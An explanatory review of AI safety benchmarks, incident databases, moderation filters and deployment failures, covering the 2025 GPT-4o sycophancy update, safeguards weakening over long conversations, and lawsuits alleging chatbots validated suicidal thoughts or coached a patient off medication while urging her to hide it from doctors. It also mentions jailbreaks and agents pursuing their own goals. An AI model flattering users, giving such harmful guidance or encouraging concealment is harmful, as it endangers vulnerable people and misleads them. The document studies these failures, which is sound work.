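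| Class | Meaning | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Documented risks with preset triggers | A fixed list of prompts that tend to produce toxic text | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Expected kinds of failure whose exact form is uncertain | Software that keeps generating new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's rules | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Problems documented elsewhere that safety tests overlook | A self-driving system that meets conditions unlike its training data | 5 |
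| Unknown unknowns | Behaviour that nobody had anticipated | AI agents that begin to follow one another like a herd | 2 |

Benchmarks use fixed questions, which suit risks that somebody has already described. This partly explains why 81% of benchmarks test such risks. The imbalance would be a bigger problem if developers relied on benchmarks alone to find dangers, but a review of benchmarks can't show whether they do.

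Other results more directly reflect the test designers' choices. Of the 210 benchmarks, 143 used only single question-and-answer exchanges. Such a test can't detect a chatbot that responds well to a patient's first message about chest pain but wrongly discounts the danger by the eleventh. Pass or fail was the main or only measure in 166 benchmarks. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for where they drew the lines. Just 72 stated clearly which risks they did not cover.

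These percentages apply to the sample and may not hold for safety benchmarks in general. Yu and colleagues searched major conferences and a preprint library, then read benchmarks in batches until they stopped finding new patterns. That happened after about 160 benchmarks, and they continued to 210 to make sure. This is a good way to discover what kinds of weakness exist, but it does not guarantee that the sample contains each kind in the right proportion. They describe the counts as indicative.

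Some of the sorting is also debatable. HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with a fixed set of harmful requests, appears among the known unknowns, although it resembles many tests in the first group. Moving a few benchmarks between these two groups would not change the overall pattern.

The five "unknown knowns" suggest that people who write safety tests don't always use what researchers in other fields have already learned. Machine learning researchers have long known that performance can fall when data change, as D'Amour and colleagues' work on unfamiliar cameras illustrates, but Yu and colleagues found that designers of safety benchmarks rarely tested for it.

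One of the two benchmarks that found unanticipated behaviour supports the case for research away from deployment. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used a language model to write large numbers of test questions, which exposed behaviours, including sycophancy, that nobody had set out to measure.

About two and a half years later, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it agreed with them about everything. In a review quoted by the AI Disclosures Project, OpenAI admitted that it had no specific deployment evaluations for sycophancy. It was researching related issues such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of its deployment process. The episode is better seen as an uptake gap, because researchers had already described sycophancy in print and OpenAI had not yet added a check for it to its release process. The project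 presents it as a sign that companies neglect research on deployed products.

### From refusal rates to real requests

Benchmarks usually report how often a model refuses harmful requests, but not how often people make them. A model could do badly on a kind of request that almost nobody sends, or do fairly well on one that arrives thousands of times a day. Yu and colleagues therefore suggest this calculation:

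estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the shares of real queries come from *WildChat*. The model refused 97.8% of the self-harm test requests and failed to refuse 2.2%. Self-harm requests made up 0.05% of real queries. Multiplying 2.2% by 0.05% gives about 11 unrefused self-harm requests per million queries.

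The paper's main table gives the following figures, to which the last column adds the result of doing the multiplication again:

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Printed result | Recalculated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.000011 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.000069 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
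| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The last two results in the main table do not follow from the inputs beside them. An appendix to the same paper reverses the two refusal rates, listing 0.806 for sexual content and 0.848 for violence. Those rates produce 0.0115 for sexual content and 0.0012 for violence, so both the refusal rates and the results appear to be swapped in the main table.

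This mistake matters because the main text names violence as the high-exposure category. Whichever refusal rates are correct, exposure is six to ten times higher for sexual content than for violence. A company using the printed table to decide where to improve its model would start with the wrong category.

The general argument holds despite the error. The model's failure rate is about nine times higher in its worst category than in its best, but the estimated exposures differ by a factor of roughly a thousand. Most of that difference comes from how often people make each kind of request, which refusal rates don't measure.

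But the formula assumes, among other things, that a product's users ask for the same things as the people in *WildChat*, who were probably not typical. If 2% of the messages to a crisis service were about self-harm (an invented figure), the same model would fail to refuse 440 requests per million instead of 11.

The calculation also assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's requests, most of which a language model wrote. But real users may hint at what they want or approach it over several messages. The calculation further assumes that a category such as violence covers the same kinds of requests in the benchmark and in *WildChat*.

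A larger problem is that refusing is not always safe. A teenager who mentions self-harm may be worse off with a flat refusal than with a careful reply. AIR 2024 gives ambiguous answers half a point, but the refusal rate includes only full refusals, so the formula counts every other answer as a failure. It also gives an insult the same weight as instructions for an attack, and it leaves out harmless requests that get dangerous answers, such as a patient with a blood clot asking whether to rest. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that *WildChat* is biased and that severity isn't measured, and they present the numbers as an illustration.

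Yu and colleagues try to include severity in a second example, which estimates what copyright violations might cost a small chatbot service. The service has 1,000 daily users who send ten queries each, or 3.65 million queries a year. About 1% of queries are attempted jailbreaks, the model fails 0.6% of copyright tests, around 0.2% of violations lead to a legal claim, and a typical award is $31,591. Multiplying these figures gives about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000.

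The estimate counts every jailbreak as involving copyright because nobody knows the real share, and this makes it too high. But the typical award is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to a few enormous awards. An expected cost requires the ordinary average, which is probably much higher. The $10,000 figure could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction. The example is still useful as a list of what someone would have to measure before a benchmark score could predict a loss.

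Yu and colleagues also built a small benchmark to show how a test could start from a particular group of users. It covers American teenagers who ask chatbots about mental health, and includes indirect hints, role-play and longer conversations as well as plain questions. The team combined the test results with estimates of how common each problem is among teenagers, how serious it is, and how many teenagers use each chatbot.

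In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave answers rated below "good" 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for OpenAI's model, mainly because its estimated share of users was 59%, compared with 3% for Anthropic's. The burden estimate would help a regulator decide which company to approach first, but a parent couldn't use it to judge which chatbot gives better answers. The figures for Google's model look unreliable, since its 10% share would imply about 7,800 such conversations a month, but the table lists 14,000.

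A language model graded the answers, and its grades exactly matched an expert's on 77% of a sample of 30. They differed mainly when the expert inferred something the teenager had not said outright. This is a serious limitation for this test, because teenagers in distress may only hint at how they feel.

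## 2025 and 2026: research priorities compared with recorded incidents

Counts of papers and benchmarks show what researchers have studied. Checking whether that matches what goes wrong when people use AI also requires a record of failures. Most of the evidence comes from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Both rely heavily on press reports.

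### How a failure gets into a database

The AI Incident Database relies mostly on manual work. Contributors send in reports, and volunteer editors check them and group those about the same event. In January 2025 the database held 869 incidents based on 4,406 media reports, about five per incident.

The OECD's monitor is almost entirely automated. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the events tagged with AI-related concepts, about 1,000 a day. A small language model removes those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents and hazards. The OECD defines an incident as an event that causes actual harm, such as injury, a violation of rights or damage to property, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly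 lead to such harm. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the label that most of its articles received.

The OECD's monitor covers far more news than volunteers could read, but the OECD does not independently verify what the articles claim. The monitor also collects articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that the system will probably misclassify later articles as a separate event. An injury in March, a lawsuit in November and a verdict two years later could therefore become three incidents. The monitor's output is also unclear, since the same page gives it as about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

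A failure enters either collection only if somebody recognises that AI was involved, a journalist hears about it and an editor thinks it worth a story. Many failures in the earlier hospital cases would not have met these conditions. If Epic's model missed a patient with sepsis and the patient died, the hospital would record a death from sepsis, and the family might never learn that a model was involved. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page gives the lack of public disclosure as the reason for starting with press reports. Rules requiring companies to report serious incidents could fill part of this gap.

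Journalists' interests also change. An analysis by the AI Incident Database found that robots and self-driving cars were among the most prominent subjects in its reports from 2015 to 2018. Coverage of self-driving cars then grew rapidly while coverage of robots declined significantly. The analysis interprets this as a change in what journalists chose to write about, so the decline does not necessarily mean that robots became safer.

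The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's cases into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks. It divides the themes into those with a rising share of media coverage, those with a declining share and those that come and go. A theme's share can fall while its number of reports rises. If reports of privacy harms went from 100 out of 1,000 to 150 out of 3,000 (invented numbers), their share would halve even though there were 50% more of them. Similarly, according to the OECD, incidents as a whole seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

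Raw counts can also mislead, because they don't account for how much people use AI. A tracker at MIT uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's reports by type of risk. TIME noted that the tracker's reports of malicious use had risen eightfold since 2022, while those of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022, so malicious use could have grown eightfold while becoming rarer per user.

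Such trends also depend on classifying the incidents consistently. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small pilot study of whether language models can do this as well as people. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified ten incidents. MIT measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, with large disagreements lowering the score more than small ones. The reviewers scored 0.31 on the severity of the harm and 0.56 on the risk level under the EU's AI Act.

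MIT then compared eight language models with the answers the two reviewers settled on after discussion. Four of the models did worse than chance on the AI Act's risk levels. After MIT revised the instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched the settled answers on all five classifications at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. MIT concludes that automated sorting is viable, but it tested the revised instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to improve them, and it plans a larger study with some cases held back. The reviewers' disagreement matters more here than the models' performance, because if two trained readers cannot agree on how bad an incident was, a chart of "severe incidents" by year means little, whoever did the sorting.

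### Risks that developers and researchers list

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared recorded incidents with the risks that developers and researchers had written down. The developers' risks came from model cards on Hugging Face, which describe a model and its limits. Of 461,181 cards in July 2024, only 14% had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing substantial. Most still had the template's request to fill them in. The remaining 9,668 cards mentioned risks 37,401 times.

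For researchers, Rao and colleagues used the MIT Risk Repository, a list of 967 risks taken from 43 published frameworks that classify the dangers of AI. For incidents, they used the 869 in the AI Incident Database. They put all three into the repository's seven categories:

| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and toxic content, and system failures and limitations | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
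| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

(The first row combines two categories, and its figure for researchers is what remains after subtracting the others.)

The paper concludes that both developers and researchers overlook malicious use and misinformation. The evidence about developers is fairly strong. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents, including one in which scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. But the closest warning that Rao and colleagues quote from a model card is that a video model "outputs realistic faces".

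The evidence about researchers is weaker. On malicious use, the difference between 17% and 22% is small enough that it could come partly from how the items were categorised. GPT-4o, a language model, categorised the incidents, while people assigned the labels in the researchers' column. When Rao and colleagues tried GPT-4o on the repository, its labels matched the human ones 83% of the time. It filed 32 risks, about 3% of the total, under malicious use when people had put them elsewhere. A similar pattern in the incidents could account for much of the five-point gap, unless GPT-4o also missed a similar number of malicious uses. Rao and colleagues argue that many of these disagreements were not mistakes, because the categories overlap. That is fair, but the overlap also means that a deepfake of a politician could count as either malicious use or misinformation.

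A more basic objection is that entries in risk frameworks don't measure research effort. A framework is meant to be complete, so it may give one line each to a danger that thousands of papers discuss and a danger that nobody has studied. The 18% for socioeconomic harm partly reflects how finely frameworks divide the subject, with separate entries for concentrated power, inequality, the devaluing of human work and environmental damage.

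The two measures can differ widely, as they do for misinformation. It makes up only 6% of the repository, yet Rao and colleagues themselves describe a strong body of research on it. In Strauss and colleagues' count of papers, it tied with medicine as the most common of the eight high-risk subjects in academic work. To compare research with incidents properly, someone would have to sort papers, grants or researchers' working hours into the same categories.

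About 96% of the risk sections behind the developers' column were exact copies of others, and the comparison counted every copy. The copies seem not to have changed the overall pattern, because bias and system failures also made up 44% and 37% of the 2,863 distinct risks that remained after Rao and colleagues removed duplicates. But many people who publish on Hugging Face have only adapted someone else's model, so the risks they copy into a model card are weak evidence of large AI companies' internal concerns.

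### Replaying chatbot failures through filters

Incident reports can also show whether existing safeguards would have helped. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, news sites and social media. They kept 68 conversations with deployed text chatbots, all with credible evidence of what the chatbot had written. They also required that each failure could bring the deployer bad publicity, legal liability or financial loss. In one conversation, Meta's BlenderBot called a Dutch politician a terrorist.

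For each conversation they also made a safe version by correcting the chatbot's answers. They then ran both sets through ten moderation systems, which are guardrails that a deployer could add to a chatbot:

| Moderation system | Unsafe conversations flagged (of 68) | Safe conversations flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| ShieldGemma | 24 | 12 |
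| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 12 |
| Mistral Moderation | 29 | 19 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Granite Guardian | 34 | 17 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| LangChain's evaluator | 47 | 8 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |

Perspective, OpenAI and Azure, the general commercial APIs, rarely raised false alarms but caught only about 10% to 50% of the failures. LLM Guard caught 76% but also flagged just over half of the safe conversations. Lakera flagged almost as many safe conversations as unsafe ones. (The paper prints different "false positive rates" for eight of the ten systems, such as 40% for LLM Guard, although 35 of 68 is 51%. Its figures are the share of a system's alarms that were false, which is a different quantity.)

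Le Jeune and colleagues give several reasons for the misses. More than a third of the incidents involved misinformation, and a filter can't distinguish true statements from false ones without a reliable source of facts. Most of the systems checked one message or exchange at a time, so they missed problems that emerged over a whole conversation. General filters also don't include a particular deployer's rules. For example, Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer false information about a discount, which a filter for hate or violence isn't designed to catch.

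General-purpose language models did much better as moderators. GPT-4o caught 61 of the 68 failures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 51, each with at most five false alarms. But they had the advantage of being given the whole conversation, along with instructions listing kinds of failure that Le Jeune and colleagues had derived from these same incidents. Their training data may also have included reports of the more famous cases. Checking every message with a large model is also slower and more expensive. Still, the result suggests that a deployer can make a filter more effective by giving it the context and the relevant rules.

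The filters may still be useful despite their low catch rates, because a conversation makes the news only after it has passed whatever safeguards the deployer had. Public failures can therefore help researchers find what filters miss, but they can't be used to measure how much filters stop. If a filter blocks 990 of 1,000 abusive replies and journalists write about the other ten, researchers who replay those ten through the same filter will find that it catches none of them.

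All four team members work for Giskard AI, which sells AI testing and benefits if existing protection looks inadequate, but they published the conversations and their code so others can check the results. They also warn against treating 68 examples as a quantitative benchmark, and nearly all the conversations are in English. They did not compare the results with the filters' scores on other tests, so they have not shown a transfer gap. The misses look more like a coverage gap, because many of these products were probably never designed to catch a false claim about a discount.

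### Incidents involving children

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a broader range of systems but a narrower group of victims. They collected 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or could credibly have done so, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor. The systems included image generators, video recommendations, toys and driverless taxis as well as chatbots. They classified each incident by the failure most directly connected with the harm.

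Of the incidents, 779 (59%) were attributed to deployment or organisational failures, 297 (22%) to misuse, 196 (15%) to the model and 59 (4%) to the handling of private data. The most common type, with 398 incidents, was the violation of contextual norms, which means using a system where it does not meet expectations of safety or suitability for children. For example, Snap added a chatbot called My AI to an app with many young users, and the chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

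Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional because the coders often disagreed. Two of them each coded the same random sample of 150 incidents before discussing any. Their agreement on the type of failure was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 before they draw firm conclusions.

That number may understate how reliable the totals for the four groups are. The coders had most trouble separating contextual violations from breaches of regulation, and improper use from malicious use. The categories in each pair belong to the same group, so confusing them would not move an incident from "deployment" to "model". However, the paper does not report agreement on the four groups themselves.

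These shares also depend on how the failures are grouped. Jiao and colleagues count overreliance and misleadingly humanlike design as a deployment failure, including in the case of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of talking to a companion chatbot. But how warm or humanlike a chatbot seems depends partly on how its developer trained it. If all 146 incidents of this type counted as model failures, the model share would rise from 15% to 26%, and the deployment share would fall from 59% to 48% but remain the largest.

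The study does not support the first half of its title, though. Jiao and colleagues did not record whether any of the systems had passed a safety benchmark, or which company had developed or deployed them. Their data show that reports about children often involve something other than a bad model output, but not how often a system that tested well went on to cause harm.

### Why one study blames models and the other blames deployment

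Le Jeune and colleagues attribute 76% of their incidents to flaws in the model, compared with 15% in the study by Jiao and colleagues. The two studies drew on very different cases. A study limited to text conversations with published transcripts will mostly find incidents in which a chatbot wrote something bad. In one of the incidents involving children, pupils at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. The girls in the pictures had never used the app, and there was no chatbot conversation to publish.

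The studies also differ in whose harm they cover. *RealHarm* covers damage to deployers, and in nearly 90% of its incidents the main damage was to a company's reputation. A company's reputation may suffer much less when a stranger uses a general image tool to humiliate a child than when the company's own chatbot says something outrageous, although the harm to the child is far worse.

Researchers could attribute even the same incident to different causes. Le Jeune and colleagues classified causes as model flaws, technical flaws or intentional abuse, with no category for an organisation's decisions. They would probably have called the Snap case a model flaw, because the chatbot gave answers that a 13-year-old should not see. Jiao and colleagues blamed the decision to make the chatbot available to 13-year-olds. Both explanations are reasonable, since either a safer model or a more careful company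 could have prevented the harm.

Assigning each incident a single cause can hide other changes that might have prevented it. At a high school near Baltimore, a weapons detector flagged a pupil's bag of crisps as a gun, and armed police handcuffed the pupil. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a model failure but thought the serious harm came from what happened next, because nobody had to check the alarm before police responded. A better detector would raise fewer false alarms, but a staff member checking the image on a screen might have stopped this one within seconds. A funder therefore cannot use either study's percentages to decide how to divide money between better models and better deployment. That would require a study that records, for each incident, one or more changes that could have prevented it.

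### Whether research should follow incidents

Rao and colleagues urge researchers to pay more attention to malicious use, misinformation and discrimination because these cause frequent and serious harm. There is a good moral case for starting with incidents, because they have real victims, who usually had no say in what researchers studied. But it would be a mistake to divide research effort simply according to each problem's share of incidents, even if the databases were complete.

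A count gives every incident the same weight. The AI Incident Database has one entry for an image search whose first female "CEO" was a Barbie doll, and another for a warehouse robot that injured workers by bursting a can of bear spray. Weighting incidents by severity would be better, but the MIT reviewers' poor agreement suggests that the weights would be hard to defend.

Some harms never become incidents. If AI gradually lowers translators' pay, the harm doesn't happen on a particular day, and no single translator's case proves it. Rao and colleagues therefore regard researchers' interest in socioeconomic harm as forward-looking rather than misplaced. Jiao and colleagues make a similar point about children who slowly become dependent on a chatbot. A low number of incidents is almost no evidence that harms like these are small. Surveys and long-term studies are better ways to look for them.

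Research is also more useful on some problems than on others. A rough estimate of its value would be:

value of research ≈ number of cases × harm per case × share of the harm that the research would prevent

Suppose a kind of scam happens 1,000 times a year and costs each victim $5,000. New research that prevented 1% of the losses would be worth about $50,000 a year. Suppose also that a chatbot's dosing errors happen 20 times a year and cost $200,000 each. Research that prevented a quarter of that harm would be worth $1 million a year. With these invented figures, the dosing research is worth twenty times as much, even though the scam is fifty times as common. The best response to the scam might be for banks to delay suspicious transfers, which needs no new AI research.

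Other risks may be rare because researchers worked on them. Incident databases don't record the attacks that a successful defence stops, so a funder who looked only at incidents would cut the research that had made those attacks rare. In the data that Rao and colleagues used, attacks on the security of AI systems made up 6% of the risks researchers described but 1% of incidents. The difference could mean that the defences work, that victims don't report attacks, or that researchers exaggerated the threat, as Gilmer and colleagues suspected they had in work on tiny changes to pictures.

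Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations by counting incidents, but they could do so by comparing systems with and without the defence, or by examining records of attempts that it blocked. Apruzzese and colleagues did something close to this when they examined phishing pages that a company's detector had handled poorly. Most of that evidence belongs to companies, so outsiders often can't tell whether a problem has been solved or never existed.

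Recorded incidents are least useful for setting research priorities when a problem is still rare. Fewer than 1% of the incidents in the database in January 2025 involved an AI system pursuing goals of its own. If researchers had divided their effort in proportion to recorded incidents, almost nobody would have worked on that problem before 2026, when AI agents reached real systems during tests. By the time a new kind of failure is common enough to show up in the counts, companies may already have built many products that have it.

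These arguments can defend almost any topic, because a researcher can always say that a danger is too slow, too secret or too far in the future to appear in a database. People who work on a risk with few recorded incidents should be able to offer other evidence for it, such as an experiment in which a model behaves dangerously under realistic conditions, or a specific account of who would cause the harm and how. They should also be able to say what result would change their minds. If they can't do both, the lack of incidents deserves some weight.

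Incident databases are most useful for finding problems to which none of these excuses applies. Fraud with AI-generated voices and faces seems to be one. It harms people now, is among the most commonly reported kinds of incident, and shows little sign of having become rare because of earlier research. Developers hardly mention it in their model cards. It is still unclear whether researchers neglect it too, because nobody has compared the incidents with a proper count of research on fraud. Some of the most useful research might also have little to do with models, such as studies of which warnings persuade a customer to stop a payment.

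## 2025 and 2026: chatbots tested alone and chatbots used by people

Incident reports rarely list the tests a system passed before it failed. But OpenAI published unusually detailed accounts of one failure, a 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, so outsiders can compare the company's checks with what happened after the release. Two research teams have also run randomised trials of whether people do better at a task when they use models that score well on tests.

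### What researchers had published about flattery

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants on four kinds of writing task and found that all five were consistently sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause of sycophancy in how developers train assistants. People compare answers and choose the one they prefer, and the developer trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict those choices. The assistant then learns to write answers that the preference model scores highly. The researchers found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched their own views. Both people and preference models sometimes favored a convincing sycophantic answer over a correct one, and training an assistant to raise its preference model scores sometimes made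 it less truthful.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows this explanation. It re-examined three collections of human preferences, including votes from Chatbot Arena, with a grader that also considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. By 2023, then, developers had good reason to test for sycophancy, but nobody knew how strongly a particular kind of feedback would encourage it.

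### How the GPT-4o update passed its checks

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several changes had each looked beneficial when engineers tested them separately, before combining them. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

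For example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, although the quality of the answers hasn't changed.

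OpenAI describes four kinds of check before a release:

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model behaves in practice | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No separate result given |
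| A/B test, which compares versions on a small number of real users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and had not told its testers to look for it. Some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their doubts and the good scores, and it released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

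The A/B test is the most instructive part because it involved real users. Testing with them did not help, since the test measured whether people liked the answers, and Sharma and colleagues had reported 18 months earlier that people sometimes like flattery. OpenAI had also just trained the model on the same kind of signal, so the test was unlikely to reveal that the training had gone too far. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, says that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

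OpenAI's rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk for some time, so this was still an uptake gap. OpenAI both developed and deployed the model, so the relevant separation was between its researchers and the people who approved releases.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers. Testers' judgement matters because the next problem may be one that no test covers. Outsiders can't easily check how often the company now blocks a release despite good test scores.

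### Safeguards in long conversations

Four months later, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that the company's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules.

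Single-prompt tests can miss this for two reasons. The first is that a long conversation gives a model more chances to fail. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to one message in 1,000, regardless of what came before. A test with 100 separate prompts has a 90% chance of finding no failures. But a user who sends 200 messages has a chance of 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, of receiving at least one dangerous reply.

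The other reason is that the failure rate may rise during the conversation, as OpenAI described, but a single prompt tests only the first reply. By the two-hundredth message, the model is also responding to everything it and the user have already written, which may look very different from anything in the test.

This was a gap in published research. Most of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed used only single exchanges, and the others did not necessarily run to hundreds of messages. OpenAI said it had learned about the weakness "over time", so the company knew before the public did, but it did not say how long it had known.

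### What the lawsuits allege

OpenAI made the statement as a lawsuit over a suicide was attracting attention. Matt and Maria Raine, a Californian couple, sued the company in 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life and validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies the allegations and argued that, to the extent anything could be called a cause, Adam's misuse or unauthorised use of ChatGPT had contributed to his death.

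Other families describe conversations that changed over weeks or months. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports on a boy who had occasionally used ChatGPT for homework and hobbies for nearly three years. His parents allege that, over about three months in 2026, ChatGPT led him from Stoic philosophy to nihilism and discussed suicide in harmful ways. They also say that 23 days before he died, he asked it directly about ending his life, and it alerted nobody.

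In another case, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her medication over about 25 days and urged her to hide this from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes the allegations as unproven and contested. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since discontinued. The company removed GPT-4o from the consumer app in February 2026, the day after she died.

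In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that a court had coordinated several such cases into one California proceeding and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced three more lawsuits, including the Habib case.

The complaints give only one side's account and can't establish how much a chatbot contributed to a death. But they describe a kind of use that differs from single-prompt tests. In the Wan case, a question about one change in dose might have looked fairly ordinary, but the whole plan, as her parents describe it, would have alarmed any doctor.

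### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's first estimates of how common such situations were:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

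(For suicide, the figure for users covers only explicit signs, while the figure for messages includes implicit ones.)

OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users in April 2025 and more than 900 million in February 2026, so 0.15% would be roughly 750,000 to 1.35 million people a week.

The estimates could be far off because crises are rare, so false alarms can outnumber correct ones, as with sepsis. Suppose 1,000 people in a million show signs of crisis, and a detector catches 900 of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 999 people by mistake and report 1,899 in total, almost twice the true number. OpenAI warns about this problem, but its post gives no error rates for its detector. The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since many people in crisis would turn to whatever is available.

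The company also built harder tests, using conversations chosen to make models fail. On more than 1,000 such conversations about mental health, its automated grader judged that the latest GPT-5 model behaved as intended 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous GPT-5 model. In August, OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. Both results can be true because the later test was harder. But the August figure only compared GPT-5 with an older model, so it didn't show how many failures remained.

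OpenAI made another set of long conversations based on real situations and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in them. It also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. The scores depend on how the company defines a good answer, and experts often disagree about that. Clinicians who rated the same responses agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

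In 2026, OpenAI developed tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. It also experimented with giving ChatGPT short summaries of safety-relevant context, to help it recognise risks that become clear only over time. OpenAI reported that the summaries improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases on GPT-5.5 Instant. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors. A mistaken note that a user is suicidal could make later conversations worse.

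Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI's own tests of its own products, although Yu and colleagues' benchmark for teenagers also included longer conversations.

### Medical advice for 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested the same models with and without users, which let them look for a transfer gap. Three doctors wrote ten cases, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right course of action for each, choosing from five options that ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each case.

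The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine they had the symptoms. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they would normally use at home. Most people in this last group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service site. The team collected 600 answers from each of the four groups between August and October 2024.

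When the researchers gave the full cases directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing the right action, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

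The transcripts show where the information was lost:

| Who named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
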